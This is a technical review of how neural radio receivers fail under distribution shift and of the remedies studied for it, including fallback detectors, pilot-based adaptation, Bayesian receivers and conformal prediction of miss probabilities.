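DeepRx, a neural receiver that Nokia researchers introduced in 2021, processes the received symbols of a whole slot and outputs a log-likelihood ratio (LLR) for every bit, without separate channel estimation, equalization or demapping. In *When Does a Neural Receiver Help?*, Ayman Elnashar of the operator e& UAE tested a public 1.23-million-parameter version from MathWorks without retraining it. Elnashar calls a departure from the training conditions "calibration drift", but the study measures error rates and does not compare predicted probabilities with observed frequencies.

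In the baseline scenario, a phone with one antenna moves at less than walking pace and sends 16-QAM symbols to a base station with two antennas. The delay spread, which measures how far apart in time the signal's reflections arrive, is 300 ns. Each of the other 15 scenarios changes one setting: the channel model, the delay spread, the modulation, the number of pilot symbols, or the Doppler shift (the change in frequency caused by motion).

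Elnashar simulated 200 slots without retransmissions at each of 11 signal-to-noise ratios from −2 to 18 dB. The table gives the ratio at which each receiver's block error rate (BLER) fell to 10%.

| Scenario | Conventional receiver | Neural receiver |
|---|---|---|
| Delay spread of 30 ns | 14.2 dB | 12.3 dB |
| Delay spread of 100 ns | 12.3 dB | 10.3 dB |
| Doppler shift of 200 Hz (about 60 km/h) | 12.5 dB | 11.6 dB |
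| Ten scenarios, including the baseline | 4.5 to 10.5 dB | Within 0.1 dB of the conventional receiver |
| QPSK (four-point grid, two bits per symbol) | 0.4 dB | 2.3 dB |
| Doppler shift of 500 Hz (about 150 km/h) | Never | 12.4 dB |
| Three pilot symbols per slot | 6.4 dB | Never |

Elnashar reports that the neural receiver gained in three scenarios, tied in ten and lost about 2 dB with QPSK. Elnashar attributes the loss to training data dominated by 16-QAM. The three gains do not include the largest, at a Doppler shift of 500 Hz, where only the neural receiver worked. The training data included Doppler shifts up to that value.

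The differences are less precise than Elnashar's standard error of about 0.3 dB suggests, because the simulated ratios are 2 dB apart. Every threshold except 11.6 dB lies 0.2 to 0.5 dB above one of these ratios, which suggests that the BLER usually dropped from far above 10% to almost nothing within a single step. If so, a gain of 2 dB means that the neural receiver succeeded one step earlier, and receivers with the same threshold could still differ by more than 1 dB.

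### Silent failure with a valid pilot pattern

The 5G standard allows the number of pilot symbols per slot to vary. MathWorks had trained the neural receiver on slots with one or two. A third pilot symbol gives a receiver more information about the channel, but with three the neural receiver lost every block at every signal-to-noise ratio from 4 dB upwards. The conventional receiver lost none at 8 dB.

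Elnashar classifies this as a silent failure, since there were no numerical errors and the LLR magnitudes were in their normal range. (64-QAM, for which the network has too few outputs per symbol, causes a hard failure instead.)

At high signal strength, about 7% of the bits were confidently wrong, meaning that the sign was wrong and the magnitude exceeded $\ln 4$, or 80% confidence. Errors at this rate could plausibly explain why every block was lost. If 7% of the signs are wrong at random and the magnitudes don't show which ones, no code can carry more than about 0.63 information bits per coded bit, and this link used a rate of 0.64.

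### Why a small correction cannot repair the decisions

One possible remedy is a second network that adds a small correction $r$ to each LLR, limited to a safety budget $\Delta$ so that it can do little harm. Elnashar proves that this cannot fix confidently wrong bits:

$$|L|>\Delta \ \text{ and } \ |r|\le\Delta \quad\Longrightarrow\quad \operatorname{sign}(L+r)=\operatorname{sign}(L)$$

With $\Delta=\ln 4\approx1.39$, a correction can raise an LLR of −5 for a transmitted 0 to at most −3.61, so the receiver still decides on a 1. No such correction can therefore bring the bit error rate before decoding below the share of confidently wrong bits, which is 7% here.

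The proof does not fully support the paper's argument. A larger budget would lower the 7% floor. More importantly, the decoder uses the magnitudes of the LLRs as well as their signs. A correction that shrinks a wrong LLR from −1.5 to −0.2 leaves the decision wrong, but the parity checks can then outweigh it. The proof therefore doesn't rule out that a bounded correction could let the decoder recover some blocks, and Elnashar did not test one. A bounded correction would still leave a large error in an LLR of −5, which favours replacing the neural receiver's output altogether.

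### Two rules for switching to the conventional receiver

Elnashar's fallback design runs both receivers on every slot, and a detector selects which receiver's LLRs go to the decoder. The first detector compares the two receivers' bit decisions and switches to the conventional receiver if they differ on more than 5% of the slot's 16,224 coded bits.

The second detector uses only the bits on which the two receivers disagree. It divides each receiver's LLR magnitudes by that receiver's median magnitude, since the two scales differ, and compares the results bit by bit. It selects the neural receiver for the slot if that receiver has the larger scaled magnitude on over half of these bits.

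| Detector | Three pilot symbols (neural receiver fails) | 500 Hz Doppler shift (conventional receiver fails) |
|---|---|---|
| Disagreement above 5% | 10% BLER at 6.4 dB | Never reaches 10% BLER |
| Confidence vote | Fails in part | 10% BLER at 12.4 dB |

Disagreement shows that at least one receiver is wrong but not which one. At 500 Hz, the first detector still chose the conventional receiver in 18% of slots at the strongest signal, and that receiver lost nearly every block. The confidence vote works there because, according to Elnashar, a conventional receiver that can no longer track the channel outputs small LLRs. With three pilot symbols, the neural receiver's wrong bits have large LLRs, so the vote sometimes chooses them.

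No tested threshold worked fully in both conditions. Thresholds of 1% and 5% worked with three pilot symbols but failed at 500 Hz, thresholds of 20% and 50% worked at 500 Hz but failed with three pilot symbols, and 10% was only partly successful in both. Using the neural receiver only when both detectors accepted it gave the same results as the first detector alone, and using it when either detector accepted it gave the same results as the second alone.

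Even where the first detector succeeded, it did so only narrowly. Between 8 and 18 dB, it switched in 84% to 100% of slots, depending on the signal-to-noise ratio. The neural receiver lost every block in this range, so the combined receiver must have lost about 16% of blocks where the detector switched in only 84% of slots. The 6.4 dB in the table is the signal-to-noise ratio at which the BLER first fell to 10%, so it would not show a rise at higher ratios.

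Elnashar recommends the disagreement detector for safety-critical links, including safety messages between vehicles, provided the conventional receiver remains reliable. It may not remain reliable in fast vehicles. At the simulated carrier frequency, a Doppler shift of 500 Hz corresponds to about 150 km/h, and ETSI's highway scenario goes up to 250 km/h.

The checksum could show which output to use in most cases where the two receivers disagree, because in both extreme scenarios one of them delivers decodable blocks. Elnashar decided against it because it can require decoding a slot twice, at about 9 ms per decoding. However, the complete chain took 85 ms per slot on the same processor, so a second attempt after a failed checksum would have added only about 11%. These times are all far too long for a 1 ms slot. On a graphics processor, Elnashar's figure of under 5% extra latency covers only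 the detector. The whole chain slowed from 32.6 to 46.0 ms because the conventional receiver had to run too.

### Detecting unfamiliar input before or inside the network

Elnashar suggests that a detector using something other than the two sets of LLRs might avoid this dilemma. Obeed and Jian (2025), in *Hybrid Neural/Traditional OFDM Receiver with Learnable Decider*, had already simulated one at Huawei. Their decider is a network of about 300,000 parameters that takes only the received pilots as input and picks one receiver before either has run. They trained it on examples labelled by which receiver made fewer bit errors, and added some from an unusual channel where they expected the neural receiver to do badly.

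The tests covered 18 channel types, most of them absent from the decider's training. On one type, the neural receiver failed and the decider chose the conventional one. On another, the neural receiver was better when the signal was weak and worse when it was strong, and the decider switched accordingly. When every slot used a random channel type, the hybrid matched or beat the better of the two receivers. These results are encouraging, but all the test channels came from the same family of standard models, and the decider is also a neural network that can encounter conditions unlike those in its training.

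In *Refining Neural Activation Patterns for Layer-Level Concept Discovery in Neural Network-Based Receivers*, Tuononen, Vu and colleagues (2025) clustered DeepRx's internal activations on familiar channels and treated any input outside these clusters as unfamiliar. The method flagged all but two samples from a channel with a 1,000 ns delay spread. It also flagged 21% of the samples from familiar channels, so a base station that used it to decide when to fall back to a conventional receiver would lose the neural receiver's gain in about a fifth of ordinary slots.

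Unfamiliar input does not always cause a neural receiver to fail. *Low-Overhead Receiver Design for Data-Dependent Superimposed Training via Deep Learning* (2026) describes a receiver trained for a speed of 108 km/h and a delay spread of 363 ns. The receiver still had a lower BLER than both reference receivers on a stationary channel with a delay spread of 93 ns, so using a detector of unfamiliar input to switch it off would have brought no benefit.

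### Adapting the receiver from its pilots

A receiver can also learn the new conditions while it operates, using pilots as training examples because their bits are known. In *Learning During Detection*, Obeed and Jian (2026) hide half of the 128 pilots in a slot from a copy of the network, have the copy estimate the hidden pilots' bits, and use the errors to update its weights. They then transfer the new weights to the working receiver, which continues to use all the pilots. The pilots have random positions and random 64-QAM values so that the network has to treat the hidden ones like data.

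Obeed and Jian trained a receiver with about 600,000 parameters in simulation and measured its calibration at delay spreads of 40 to 50 ns. They then raised the delay spread to between 450 and 500 ns.

| | 40–50 ns, before the shift | 450–500 ns, no adaptation | 450–500 ns, after 500 updates |
|---|---|---|---|
| Expected calibration error (ECE) | 0.0014 | 0.0327 | 0.0012 |
| Temperature | 0.97 | 1.48 | 0.99 |
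| Achievable decoding rate per coded bit | 0.770 | 0.592 | 0.685 |
| Bit error rate after decoding, at 10 dB | $4.8\times10^{-6}$ | $3.1\times10^{-2}$ | $6.3\times10^{-4}$ |

A temperature of 1.48 means that when the shifted receiver produced an LLR of 3 (95% confidence), the correct value was typically about 2 (88%). Adaptation removed this overconfidence, and Obeed and Jian conclude that adaptation repairs the receiver's uncertainty estimates as well as its decisions.

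The rise in the decoding rate from 0.592 to 0.685 combines the two effects, because the rate depends both on how much information the LLRs carry about the bits and on whether their scale is right. Tasin and Arafat make a similar point about coded comparisons, which in their simulations measured LLR scaling as much as equalization quality. Dividing the shifted receiver's LLRs by 1.48 and recomputing the rate would separate the effects, but Obeed and Jian do not report that calculation.

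If the correct LLRs follow the Gaussian distribution from the theory of linear correction, dividing by the temperature would raise the rate from 0.59 to about 0.62. This is roughly a third of the total gain, and the rest would come from better decisions. The Gaussian assumption seems reasonable here because it predicts an ECE of about 0.036 before adaptation, close to the measured 0.0327.

After adaptation, the ECE was slightly lower than before the shift, but the bit error rate at 10 dB was about 130 times higher. The receiver's confidence had fallen to match its lower accuracy. Some of the increase in errors may be unavoidable, because a longer delay spread makes the channel harder to estimate from the same number of pilots.

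### Recovery time and error on a stable channel

In a separate test at 8 dB, Obeed and Jian raised the delay spread once and then held it constant. The bit error rate first fell below $10^{-3}$ within 200 ms after a rise of 150 ns, and after 560 ms for a rise of 250 ns. It first fell below $10^{-4}$ after 280 ms and 2.2 seconds, respectively, but settled at an average above $10^{-4}$ in both cases. Without adaptation, the error rate stayed at its higher level indefinitely.

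Obeed and Jian consider 560 ms fast, because delay spread normally changes over seconds. But a car that sends 50 messages a second sends 28 in that time, and each has its own deadline. *Online Learning via Learned Latent Bayesian Tracking* (2026) describes the inability to adapt within milliseconds as a major obstacle to deploying neural receivers.

After a rise of only 50 ns, the original receiver still had a bit error rate below $10^{-5}$, and adaptation raised it to $2.3\times10^{-4}$. Each update uses a limited number of pilots to estimate which way to change the weights, so it contains random error. With a fixed step size, the weights keep fluctuating around their best values. When the channel is changing, these fluctuations cause fewer errors than outdated weights would, but on a stable channel they only add errors.

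Obeed and Jian therefore recommend updating only when a detector finds that the channel has changed. The receiver could detect such a change by measuring its own loss on the hidden pilots, because it already knows their correct bits. Elnashar's two detectors have no known bits to check against.

### Learning from the decoder's own output

Because pilots are scarce and data symbols are plentiful, a 2018 method uses the data symbols as training examples. The receiver decodes a block, re-encodes the result to reconstruct the transmitted bits, and uses these bits as the correct answers for training. When decoding succeeds, the error-correcting code has fixed the receiver's mistakes, so the network can learn from the corrections.

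Obeed and Jian compared learning from the decoder with learning from pilots on a channel whose delay spread rose and fell repeatedly. At the peaks, the receiver had a bit error rate of $4.5\times10^{-2}$ without adaptation. Learning from the decoder raised it to $1.1\times10^{-1}$, while learning from pilots kept it below $9\times10^{-3}$.

They explain the harm as a self-reinforcing error. A shift in the channel worsens the LLRs, and some blocks decode wrongly. Training on the incorrect reconstructed bits moves the weights in the wrong direction, which worsens the next LLRs and causes even more blocks to decode wrongly. Pilots break this cycle because their values are correct however badly the receiver performs. The receiver that learned from the decoder also recovered slowly after a peak had passed, since it first had to undo the harmful weight updates.

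The comparison depends on signal strength and the code. When half of the coded bits carry information, the decoder method was better than pilots by a factor of 1.2 at 10 dB and 1.5 at 12 dB, because it had about twelve times as many training symbols. Below 8 dB, its bit error rate rose to about 0.5, which is no better than guessing. With a weaker code, in which 70% of the coded bits carry information, the bit error rate stayed above 0.4 even at 12 dB.

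This explanation does not fit well with the fact that Obeed and Jian discarded blocks that failed an integrity check. A 5G checksum catches almost every failed block, so with one the receiver should have run out of training examples and stayed unchanged. The collapse therefore suggests that the simulation used a weaker check, and a real 5G link might suffer less from this problem. The method would still not help during a severe shift, when no blocks decode.

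### Wider training and shortcuts in the pilots

The most direct remedy is to train on more varied conditions, but it is hard to know which conditions to vary. Elnashar acknowledges that the MathWorks network might not have failed if its training data had contained slots with three pilot symbols.

*Fixed pilot sequences can overstate the gains of learned MIMO-OFDM receivers* (Tasin and Al-Imran, 2026) identifies an easily overlooked problem in simulations, which often send the same pilot values in every slot. A strongly driven power amplifier distorts these pilots the same way each time, leaving a fixed pattern of errors in the channel estimate. A network can memorize and cancel this pattern, and will then seem to have learned to correct the amplifier's distortion.

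One study trained an established type of neural receiver on one pilot sequence and tested it on 32 others. At 30 dB, it made 28% fewer bit errors than a conventional receiver on the training sequence but 17% more on the others. Nine times as much training narrowed this gap, with the neural receiver making 49% fewer errors than the conventional one on the training sequence and 34% fewer on the others.

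In practice, 5G pilot values change from slot to slot. A network trained on the simulator's default pilot sequence made 21% more errors than the conventional receiver in the other 19 slots of the same cell. In a coded link, the extra signal needed for unseen pilots depended on the strength of the code. It was about 0.5 dB when half of the coded bits carried information. When three quarters did, it was at least 5.6 dB after short training and 0.8 dB after long training.

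Training with random pilots removed the gap, and training with a pool of 16 pilot sequences was almost as effective. Parameters tied to particular positions in the slot, more than half of the network's 3 million, stored the memorized pattern. When Tasin and Al-Imran replaced them with parameters shared across positions, the gap fell to about one percentage point, even with a single training sequence. They also found that smoothing the conventional channel estimate across frequencies, which requires no training, cut errors by about 30% at short delay spreads. Comparing a neural receiver with a weak conventional one can therefore also overstate the neural receiver's gain.

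### Smaller learned modules in a conventional chain

A network that replaces less of the receiver has fewer opportunities to learn such shortcuts. *Has The Physical Layer Matured?* (2026) distinguishes four levels of learned receiver, from a single neural block that keeps the existing interfaces to one network that replaces the whole chain. It notes that behaviour under distribution shift is much harder to characterize for neural networks than for classical receivers, whose performance engineers can derive under a stated channel model.

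EqDeepRx, the receiver from Honkala and colleagues, combines small neural networks with conventional equalizers. It was trained only on a simulated large urban cell, where it needed over 4 dB less signal than a conventional receiver. On two channel models not used in training, its advantage fell to about 2 dB.

Honkala and colleagues also added a frequency offset between phone and base station that was missing from the training data. At lower speeds the offset made almost no difference. At 30 to 35 m/s with one pilot symbol, the BLER stopped falling as the signal improved. Adding a second pilot symbol or training with offsets prevented this. In another test, with four simultaneous transmissions, a receiver trained on two needed 1.5 dB more signal than one whose training had included four. Including four in training caused no loss when the receiver handled two.

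These results fit the idea that conventional stages limit the performance loss under shifted conditions, but they do not prove it. Honkala and colleagues compared EqDeepRx with less modular networks only under unshifted or mildly shifted conditions, and none of the studies tested a whole-chain network and a modular one under the same severe shift.

### Choosing between the remedies

| Remedy | What it requires | Failure that can remain |
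|---|---|---|
| Wider training | Foreseeing the condition and simulating it | Any setting that nobody included |
| Adaptation from pilots | About 1.7 to 2.5 times the computation, and either new pilot rules or 7% of the symbols | Losses before recovery, and a small error on a stable channel |
| Fallback | A conventional receiver and a rule for choosing | The rule picks the wrong receiver, or both fail |
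| Smaller learned modules | Conventional stages that suit the link | Conditions that neither the stages nor the training cover |

Wider training is the natural first step because it adds no overhead during operation, but it does not reveal when a condition is missing from the training data. Fallback can act within the same slot and is the only one of these remedies that helps with the first block after an abrupt change. However, it can perform only as well as the better of its two receivers, and Obeed and Jian note that after a large shift the conventional receiver can set that limit. Adaptation can exceed the limit, but only after the receiver has processed enough pilots. *How Big Should a Wireless Foundation Model Be?* (2026) proposes a less demanding form of adaptation that updates only about 11% of a network's parameters.

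The remedies have different weaknesses, so they should work best in combination: a modular receiver, varied training, a fallback for sudden changes, and adaptation that runs only when the pilots show a shift. Nobody has simulated all four together. Of these studies, only *Learning During Detection* measured calibration before and after its remedy, so it is unknown whether varied training or a modular design also keeps confidence values calibrated.

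### Simulated channels, few antennas and high error rates

All of these results come from simulated channels, most from the standard models that 3GPP publishes. The shift from one such model to another may be smaller than the shift from any of them to the channel on a real street. Elnashar's simulations assumed perfect synchronization and a single user. Like Obeed and Jian's adaptation tests, they used one transmitting and two receiving antennas, while commercial base stations often have dozens. Honkala and colleagues simulated 16 receiving antennas and up to four simultaneous transmissions.

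The error rates are also far above those of ultra-reliable low-latency communication (URLLC). Elnashar compared receivers at a BLER of 10%, which is 10,000 times the general URLLC target. Even 200 slots without a failure would show, with 95% confidence, only that the BLER is below about 1.5%. Obeed and Jian's calibration results come from 800 coded blocks per condition, enough to show a large change in temperature but not a failure that affects one block in 100,000. A detector that misses one silent failure in a thousand would show no misses in most of these simulations. If every slot used a pilot pattern that the neural receiver cannot handle, those misses alone would cause 100 times the losses that URLLC allows.

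## Simulations of methods that produce uncertainty estimates for radio tasks

Obeed and Jian corrected their receiver's overconfidence by retraining a single set of weights and left a Bayesian treatment of those weights to future work. Other researchers have simulated Bayesian receivers or applied conformal prediction to the output of an unchanged network.

### Turning disagreement into a confidence value

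Bayesian learning starts with a prior $p(\phi)$, which describes how plausible each setting of the network's weights $\phi$ is before training. The training data $\mathcal{D}$, with inputs $x_i$ and correct answers $y_i$, turn it into the posterior

$$p(\phi\mid\mathcal{D})\propto p(\phi)\prod_i p(y_i\mid x_i,\phi)$$

A setting of the network's weights counts for more if it was plausible to begin with and gives the correct answers high probability. The final prediction is the average of the predictions from all settings, weighted by their posterior probability. This average is too hard to compute exactly for a neural network, so practical methods approximate it with a few samples. Langevin Monte Carlo adds random noise to each training step, so the weights move among settings that fit the data about equally well. Cohen and colleagues ran it for 100 steps and then kept 20 sets of weights.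 Monte Carlo dropout switches off random parts of the network on each run, so every run uses a slightly different network.

Suppose four of five sampled networks give a bit a 99.9% chance of being 0 and the fifth gives 50%. Averaging their probabilities gives 90%, or a log-likelihood ratio (LLR) of 2.2, while each of the four alone would give 6.9. Averaging their LLRs instead would give 5.5, or 99.6%, and almost erase the fifth network's influence.

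A decoder needs only the average probability, but a controller can also use how much the networks disagree. One measure of disagreement is the entropy of the average prediction minus the average entropy of the individual predictions, where entropy is 1 bit for a fair coin toss and 0 for a certain outcome. This measure is 0 if ten networks all predict 50%, and 0.92 bits if five predict 99% and five predict 1%.

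A small ensemble will usually miss rare disagreement among plausible weight settings. If 1% of those settings would give a different answer, a random sample of five contains none of them 95% of the time.

### Running time and access to the model

Each dropout sample requires another run of the network, which adds delay. *An Uncertainty-Driven Hybrid Deep Learning Approach for Broad-Coverage RF Modulation Recognition* (2026) reports times for a system that identifies the modulation of a radio signal. Its main network takes 0.138 ms. A separate network then runs 30 times with dropout to estimate the uncertainty, which takes 0.7 ms in total. When the uncertainty is high, the system either runs a third network, which takes 15.2 ms, or rejects the signal as unfamiliar. These times may suit a spectrum monitor, but the uncertainty estimate alone would take most of the one-millisecond latency budget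 of ultra-reliable low-latency communication (URLLC).

Parallel hardware can shorten the wait but doesn't reduce the amount of computation. *Resource-Efficient and Robust Inference of Deep and Bayesian Neural Networks* (2025) calls Monte Carlo dropout practical but coarse. The method's uncertainty estimates depend on the chosen dropout rate, and it often needs more runs than methods that require more computation to train.

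Limited access to the model is another obstacle. According to *Calibrating Wireless AI via Meta-Learned Context-Dependent Conformal Prediction*, Bayesian learning cannot be used when an operator has only a pre-trained model. Dropout is a partial exception because an engineer can switch it on in a finished network, but this requires access to the network's internals, which an operator who buys a control application from another company may not have.

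### When every sampled model is wrong in the same way

Cohen and colleagues explain that exact Bayesian learning guarantees calibration only if the model family is well specified, meaning that the network can represent the process that generated the data. For continuous quantities such as distance, the usual models also assume that the predicted distribution has a single peak.

Suppose a phone is equally likely to be 20 m or 60 m from the base station, and the model can output only a Gaussian distribution. The best fit has a mean of 40 m and a standard deviation of 20 m, so it peaks at a distance where the phone never is. As the training data grow, the disagreement between the sampled models shrinks towards zero, but the error remains. Cohen and colleagues consider such problems likely in radio, where small devices need simple models and data for any particular network configuration are limited.

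Robust Bayesian learning changes the training objective so that outliers and wrong assumptions do less damage. Cohen and colleagues report that this partly corrects the problem in experiments that include modulation classification and localization, but it has no formal guarantee when the model family is wrong.

### A receiver that averages at every stage

*Uncertainty-Aware and Reliable Neural MIMO Receivers via Modular Bayesian Deep Learning* (Raviv, Park and colleagues, 2023) applies Bayesian learning inside a receiver in which one network's confidence is passed to another as input. The base station has four antennas and receives signals from four phones at once, so the signals overlap. A classical way to separate them is soft interference cancellation, in which the receiver roughly estimates every phone's symbol, then re-estimates each one after subtracting the expected contribution of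 the other three phones, and repeats.

In one of the simulated channels, a neighbouring phone's signal arrives at 37% of the wanted signal's amplitude. Suppose that phone sends +1 or −1 and the receiver guesses correctly 60% of the time. If the receiver correctly assigns its guess a probability of 60%, it subtracts a fifth of the neighbour's estimated signal, and the interference power falls by 4% on average. If it assigns 99%, it subtracts nearly all of the estimated signal. Each wrong guess then almost doubles the interfering amplitude, and the average interference power rises by 57%.

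Raviv and colleagues started from DeepSIC, an existing design that uses a separate small neural network, or module, to estimate each phone's symbol in each round. Four phones and three rounds require 12 modules. From the second round on, each module takes in the received signal and the probabilities that the previous round assigned to the other phones' symbols.

Conventional Bayesian learning samples weights for the whole receiver, runs it several times and averages only the final outputs, so overconfident probabilities still pass between modules within each run. The modular version runs each module five times with different dropout masks, averages the five outputs and passes the average on. It also trains the rounds in order, so later modules learn from inputs that are already averaged. Both versions need about five times the computation of the ordinary receiver. Raviv and colleagues applied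 the same method to the decoder, with three samples for each of its five iterations.

Raviv and colleagues trained the equalizer on a few hundred pilots per block, with 384 for 8-PSK, which has eight points on a circle. On a fixed linear channel, modular Bayesian learning needed up to 1 dB less signal than ordinary training to reach the same symbol error rate with 8-PSK, and at most 0.2 dB less with the simpler four-point grid. Conventional Bayesian learning did worse than ordinary training on this channel, although it did better on a channel with hardware distortion. Raviv and colleagues explain that it calibrated the receiver's output but not the modules inside.

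To isolate the effect of calibration, Raviv and colleagues also simulated an equalizer with a single round, in which the modular and conventional Bayesian versions are identical. The Bayesian equalizer made about as many symbol errors as the ordinary one but had a lower expected calibration error (ECE), and the decoder then made fewer bit errors. This matches the theory that better LLRs help a decoder even when the decisions stay the same. A fitted temperature might achieve some of that gain with almost no extra computation at run time, but they did not include one in the comparison.

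The gain reached 1.6 dB for the complete receiver. The Bayesian equalizer and the Bayesian decoder each contributed up to 0.8 dB on a simulated indoor channel with moving users. The gains grew as the signal improved, because Bayesian learning addresses uncertainty from scarce training data, not from noise. Each result comes from about 600,000 symbols, too few to measure error rates as low as URLLC requires.

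Retraining is another drawback, since the equalizer used 500 optimization steps to adapt to the channel. *Online Learning of Modular Bayesian Deep Receivers* (2025) develops a version that adapts in single steps as new data arrive. Raviv and colleagues caution that their method may not improve reliability when its assumptions about the data are wrong, and suggest combining it with robust Bayesian learning or conformal prediction.

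### The first conformal predictors for radio

*Calibrating AI Models for Few-Shot Demodulation via Conformal Prediction* (Cohen, Park and colleagues, 2022) introduced conformal prediction to this field, applying it to received symbols. In a longer paper that year, Cohen and colleagues also used it to identify modulation types and predict signal strength. All three tasks had a coverage target of 90%. Cohen and colleagues compared the conformal sets with uncorrected sets, which rely on the model's own probabilities. For symbols and modulation types, an uncorrected set includes the most likely answers until their probabilities add up to 90%.

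| Task | Test | Uncorrected sets | Conformal sets |
|---|---|---|---|
| Find the transmitted symbol among eight | 50 simulated frames with 100 test symbols each | Below 90% when pilots were few | Above 90%, with larger sets that shrank as pilots were added |
| Identify one of 24 modulation types | 32 runs with 4,800 examples for training and calibration | Below 90% on average, with a wide spread between runs | At least 90% on average, with a narrower spread |
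| Predict the next signal strength | Two recorded series, one outdoors and one indoors | Below 90% | Approached 90%, with intervals about 8% wider |

The 8% increase is small, which suggests that the uncorrected intervals already had close to 90% coverage. If the prediction errors were Gaussian and widening every interval by 8% raised coverage to 90%, the original coverage would have been about 87%. This task used the online version of conformal prediction on real recordings, but the predictions were not used to control anything.

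In the symbol task, a hardware fault in the transmitter distorted the grid, and the receiver trained a new network for every frame on that frame's pilots. Bayesian learning with 20 sets of weights also failed to reach 90% when pilots were few. However, using its probabilities as conformal scores generally led to smaller sets than using those of an ordinary network.

Split conformal prediction used half of the pilots for calibration. At 90% coverage, it needs at least nine calibration pilots to exclude any grid point, so with fewer than 18 pilots every set contains all eight. Cross-validation produced smaller sets but required more training. Its most thorough form trains one network per pilot, so 20 pilots require 2,400 training steps per frame if each network takes the 120 steps that Cohen and colleagues used for an ordinary network. For classifying modulation types, six networks were enough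 to produce smaller sets than a single split.

An ordinary LDPC decoder also cannot use a set of possible grid points, because it needs a log-likelihood ratio for every bit. Sets are more useful to a controller, which can choose an action that works for every value in the set.

### Fixing the budget and estimating the miss probability

Many controllers can only act on a prediction set of limited size. A base station, for example, may have time to probe only two beams, however uncertain the prediction is. Ordinary conformal prediction fixes the reliability and lets the set grow. In *Post-Hoc Conformal Prediction for Reliable Wireless Communications*, Su, Zhu and colleagues instead fill the set up to a fixed budget and then estimate the probability that it misses the true answer.

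Their basic method is backward conformal prediction. It needs the scores $s_1,\dots,s_n$ of the true answers in $n$ calibration cases, where a high score means a poor fit, and the score $q$ of the likeliest answer that the budget excludes. The estimated miss probability is

$$\hat\alpha=\frac{s_1+\dots+s_n+q}{(n+1)\,q}$$

In the earlier beam example, the network gave the best beams of nine calibration phones probabilities between 0.92 and 0.08. Their scores, $-\ln p$, add up to 6.25. A new phone has predicted probabilities of 0.55, 0.32, 0.09 and 0.04, and the base station can probe two beams. The most likely excluded beam has a probability of 0.09, so its score is $q=2.41$. The estimated miss probability is then $\hat\alpha=(6.25+2.41)/24.1$, or 36%, whereas the network's probabilities for the two excluded beams add up to only 13%.

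The estimate is deliberately cautious. With many calibration cases, it approaches the average calibration score divided by $q$, which is the bound given by Markov's inequality. This bound holds for any distribution of non-negative scores but is often far from exact. A refined version replaces each calibration score with 0 if that case's set contained the true answer and with the case's own $q$ if it did not. The refined estimate is never larger than the basic one. If $q$ is the same in every case and 100 of 1,000 calibration sets miss the true answer, the refined estimate is 101/1,001, or about 10%.

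Neither version can report a miss probability below $1/(n+1)$, so rare misses require as many calibration cases as in ordinary conformal prediction.

### An average guarantee and a high-probability guarantee

Both versions of backward conformal prediction satisfy the average-ratio guarantee:

$$\mathbb{E}\left[\frac{\mathbf{1}(\text{miss})}{\hat\alpha}\right]\le 1$$

Each hit counts as 0 and each miss as $1/\hat\alpha$, so a miss counts as 5 if the estimate $\hat\alpha$ was 20% and as 100 if it was 1%. The average over all cases must not exceed 1.

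The proof for the basic version divides each of the ten scores in the beam example, including the score of the new phone's best beam, by their average. The ten ratios average exactly 1, and because the cases are exchangeable, the new phone's ratio has an expected value of 1. If the set misses the best beam, that beam's score is at least $q$, so its ratio is at least $1/\hat\alpha$. Counting $1/\hat\alpha$ for a miss and 0 for a hit therefore gives an expected value of at most 1.

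Under this guarantee, a controller that acts only on low estimates can still have a higher error rate than those estimates indicate. Suppose a base station uses its two-beam set when $\hat\alpha$ is at most 5% and otherwise measures all the beams. The guarantee then means that at most 5% of all phones get a set that misses. If only a fifth of the phones get a set, up to a quarter of those sets could miss.

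A different guarantee, called probably approximately correct (PAC), applies when the budget is an average, for instance two beams per phone, with one beam for easy cases and four for hard ones. The base station then needs a single threshold, and the method reports a single miss probability, for all phones. With a failure level of 10%, the reported value is at least as high as the true miss probability for 90% of the calibration sets an engineer might have collected. The probably correct reliability of Angjelichinoski and colleagues has the same form.

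The PAC method adds a safety margin to the miss rate in the calibration data. Because the engineer uses the same data to choose the threshold, the margin has to be large enough for every possible threshold. The simplest version of the margin is 3.9 percentage points with 1,000 cases and a failure level of 10%. Su and colleagues use a sharper margin that varies with the miss rate.

### Results on three tasks

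Su and colleagues tested the average-ratio guarantee by computing the average ratio on test cases. If the result, averaged over many runs, is above 1, the estimates are too low. They ran each simulation 500 times with different random calibration and test cases. They compared the conformal estimates with uncorrected ones, which add up the model's probabilities for all excluded answers.

| Task | Budget | Uncorrected estimates | Conformal estimates |
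|---|---|---|---|
| Find which of four Wi-Fi subcarriers has interference | A limit on how many subcarriers to treat | Ratio often above 1, especially when the interference was weak | Ratio at most 1 in every setting |
| Estimate a phone's distance, to focus a beam on it | At least 90%, 80% or 70% of the ideal beam gain | Ratio well above 1 in every setting | Ratio at most 1 in every setting |
| Choose which of eight beams to probe | 1, 2 or 3 beams | Ratio well above 1, and PAC requirement violated | Ratio below 1, and PAC requirement met |

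The interference detector was trained on about 120,000 examples per subcarrier, with interference from 10 dB stronger to 10 dB weaker than the signal. Its probabilities were least reliable in tests with the weakest interference, where detection is harder but the network stayed overconfident. The conformal guarantee also held when treating some subcarriers counted twice as much as treating others.

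*Reliable Narrowband Interference Detection via Backward Conformal Prediction* (2026), an earlier conference paper by the same group, included temperature scaling. With four subcarriers, scaling brought the estimates closer to the true miss rate, but they were still too low for some budgets. With 16 subcarriers and unequal costs, the ratios were substantially higher with temperature scaling than with the uncorrected probabilities, and a larger calibration set did not fix this. The paper's explanation is that a single temperature does not directly correct the miss probability of a set whose size depends on costs and a budget.

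In the distance task, a large antenna array focuses its beam on a point, and the set is the range of distances at which a phone would get enough gain. The uncorrected estimates did worst with the strongest signal and the strictest gain requirement. Many of the misses had an estimated miss probability close to zero. One miss with an estimate of 0.01% adds 10,000 to the sum, which raises the average over 200 test cases by 50.

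To get these probabilities, Su and colleagues estimated the distance with a classical algorithm rather than a neural network, and modeled its errors with a gamma distribution that had one fitted parameter. They fitted the parameter to 2,500 examples, so scarce data is unlikely to explain the overconfidence. More likely, the errors do not follow a gamma distribution, which would make this another case of a wrong model family.

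The beam task used 85,157 simulated phone positions in an outdoor scene, with nine tenths of them for training. A neural network predicted the best beam from the phone's location. The average-budget sets used the intended number of beams on average, and this average varied less between runs when the calibration set was larger.

The two guarantees are not interchangeable. In the beam task, the refined backward method had slightly lower errors than the PAC method but failed the PAC requirement in most settings. The basic backward method's estimates are so cautious that it met the requirement without being designed to, but it had the largest errors of the three.

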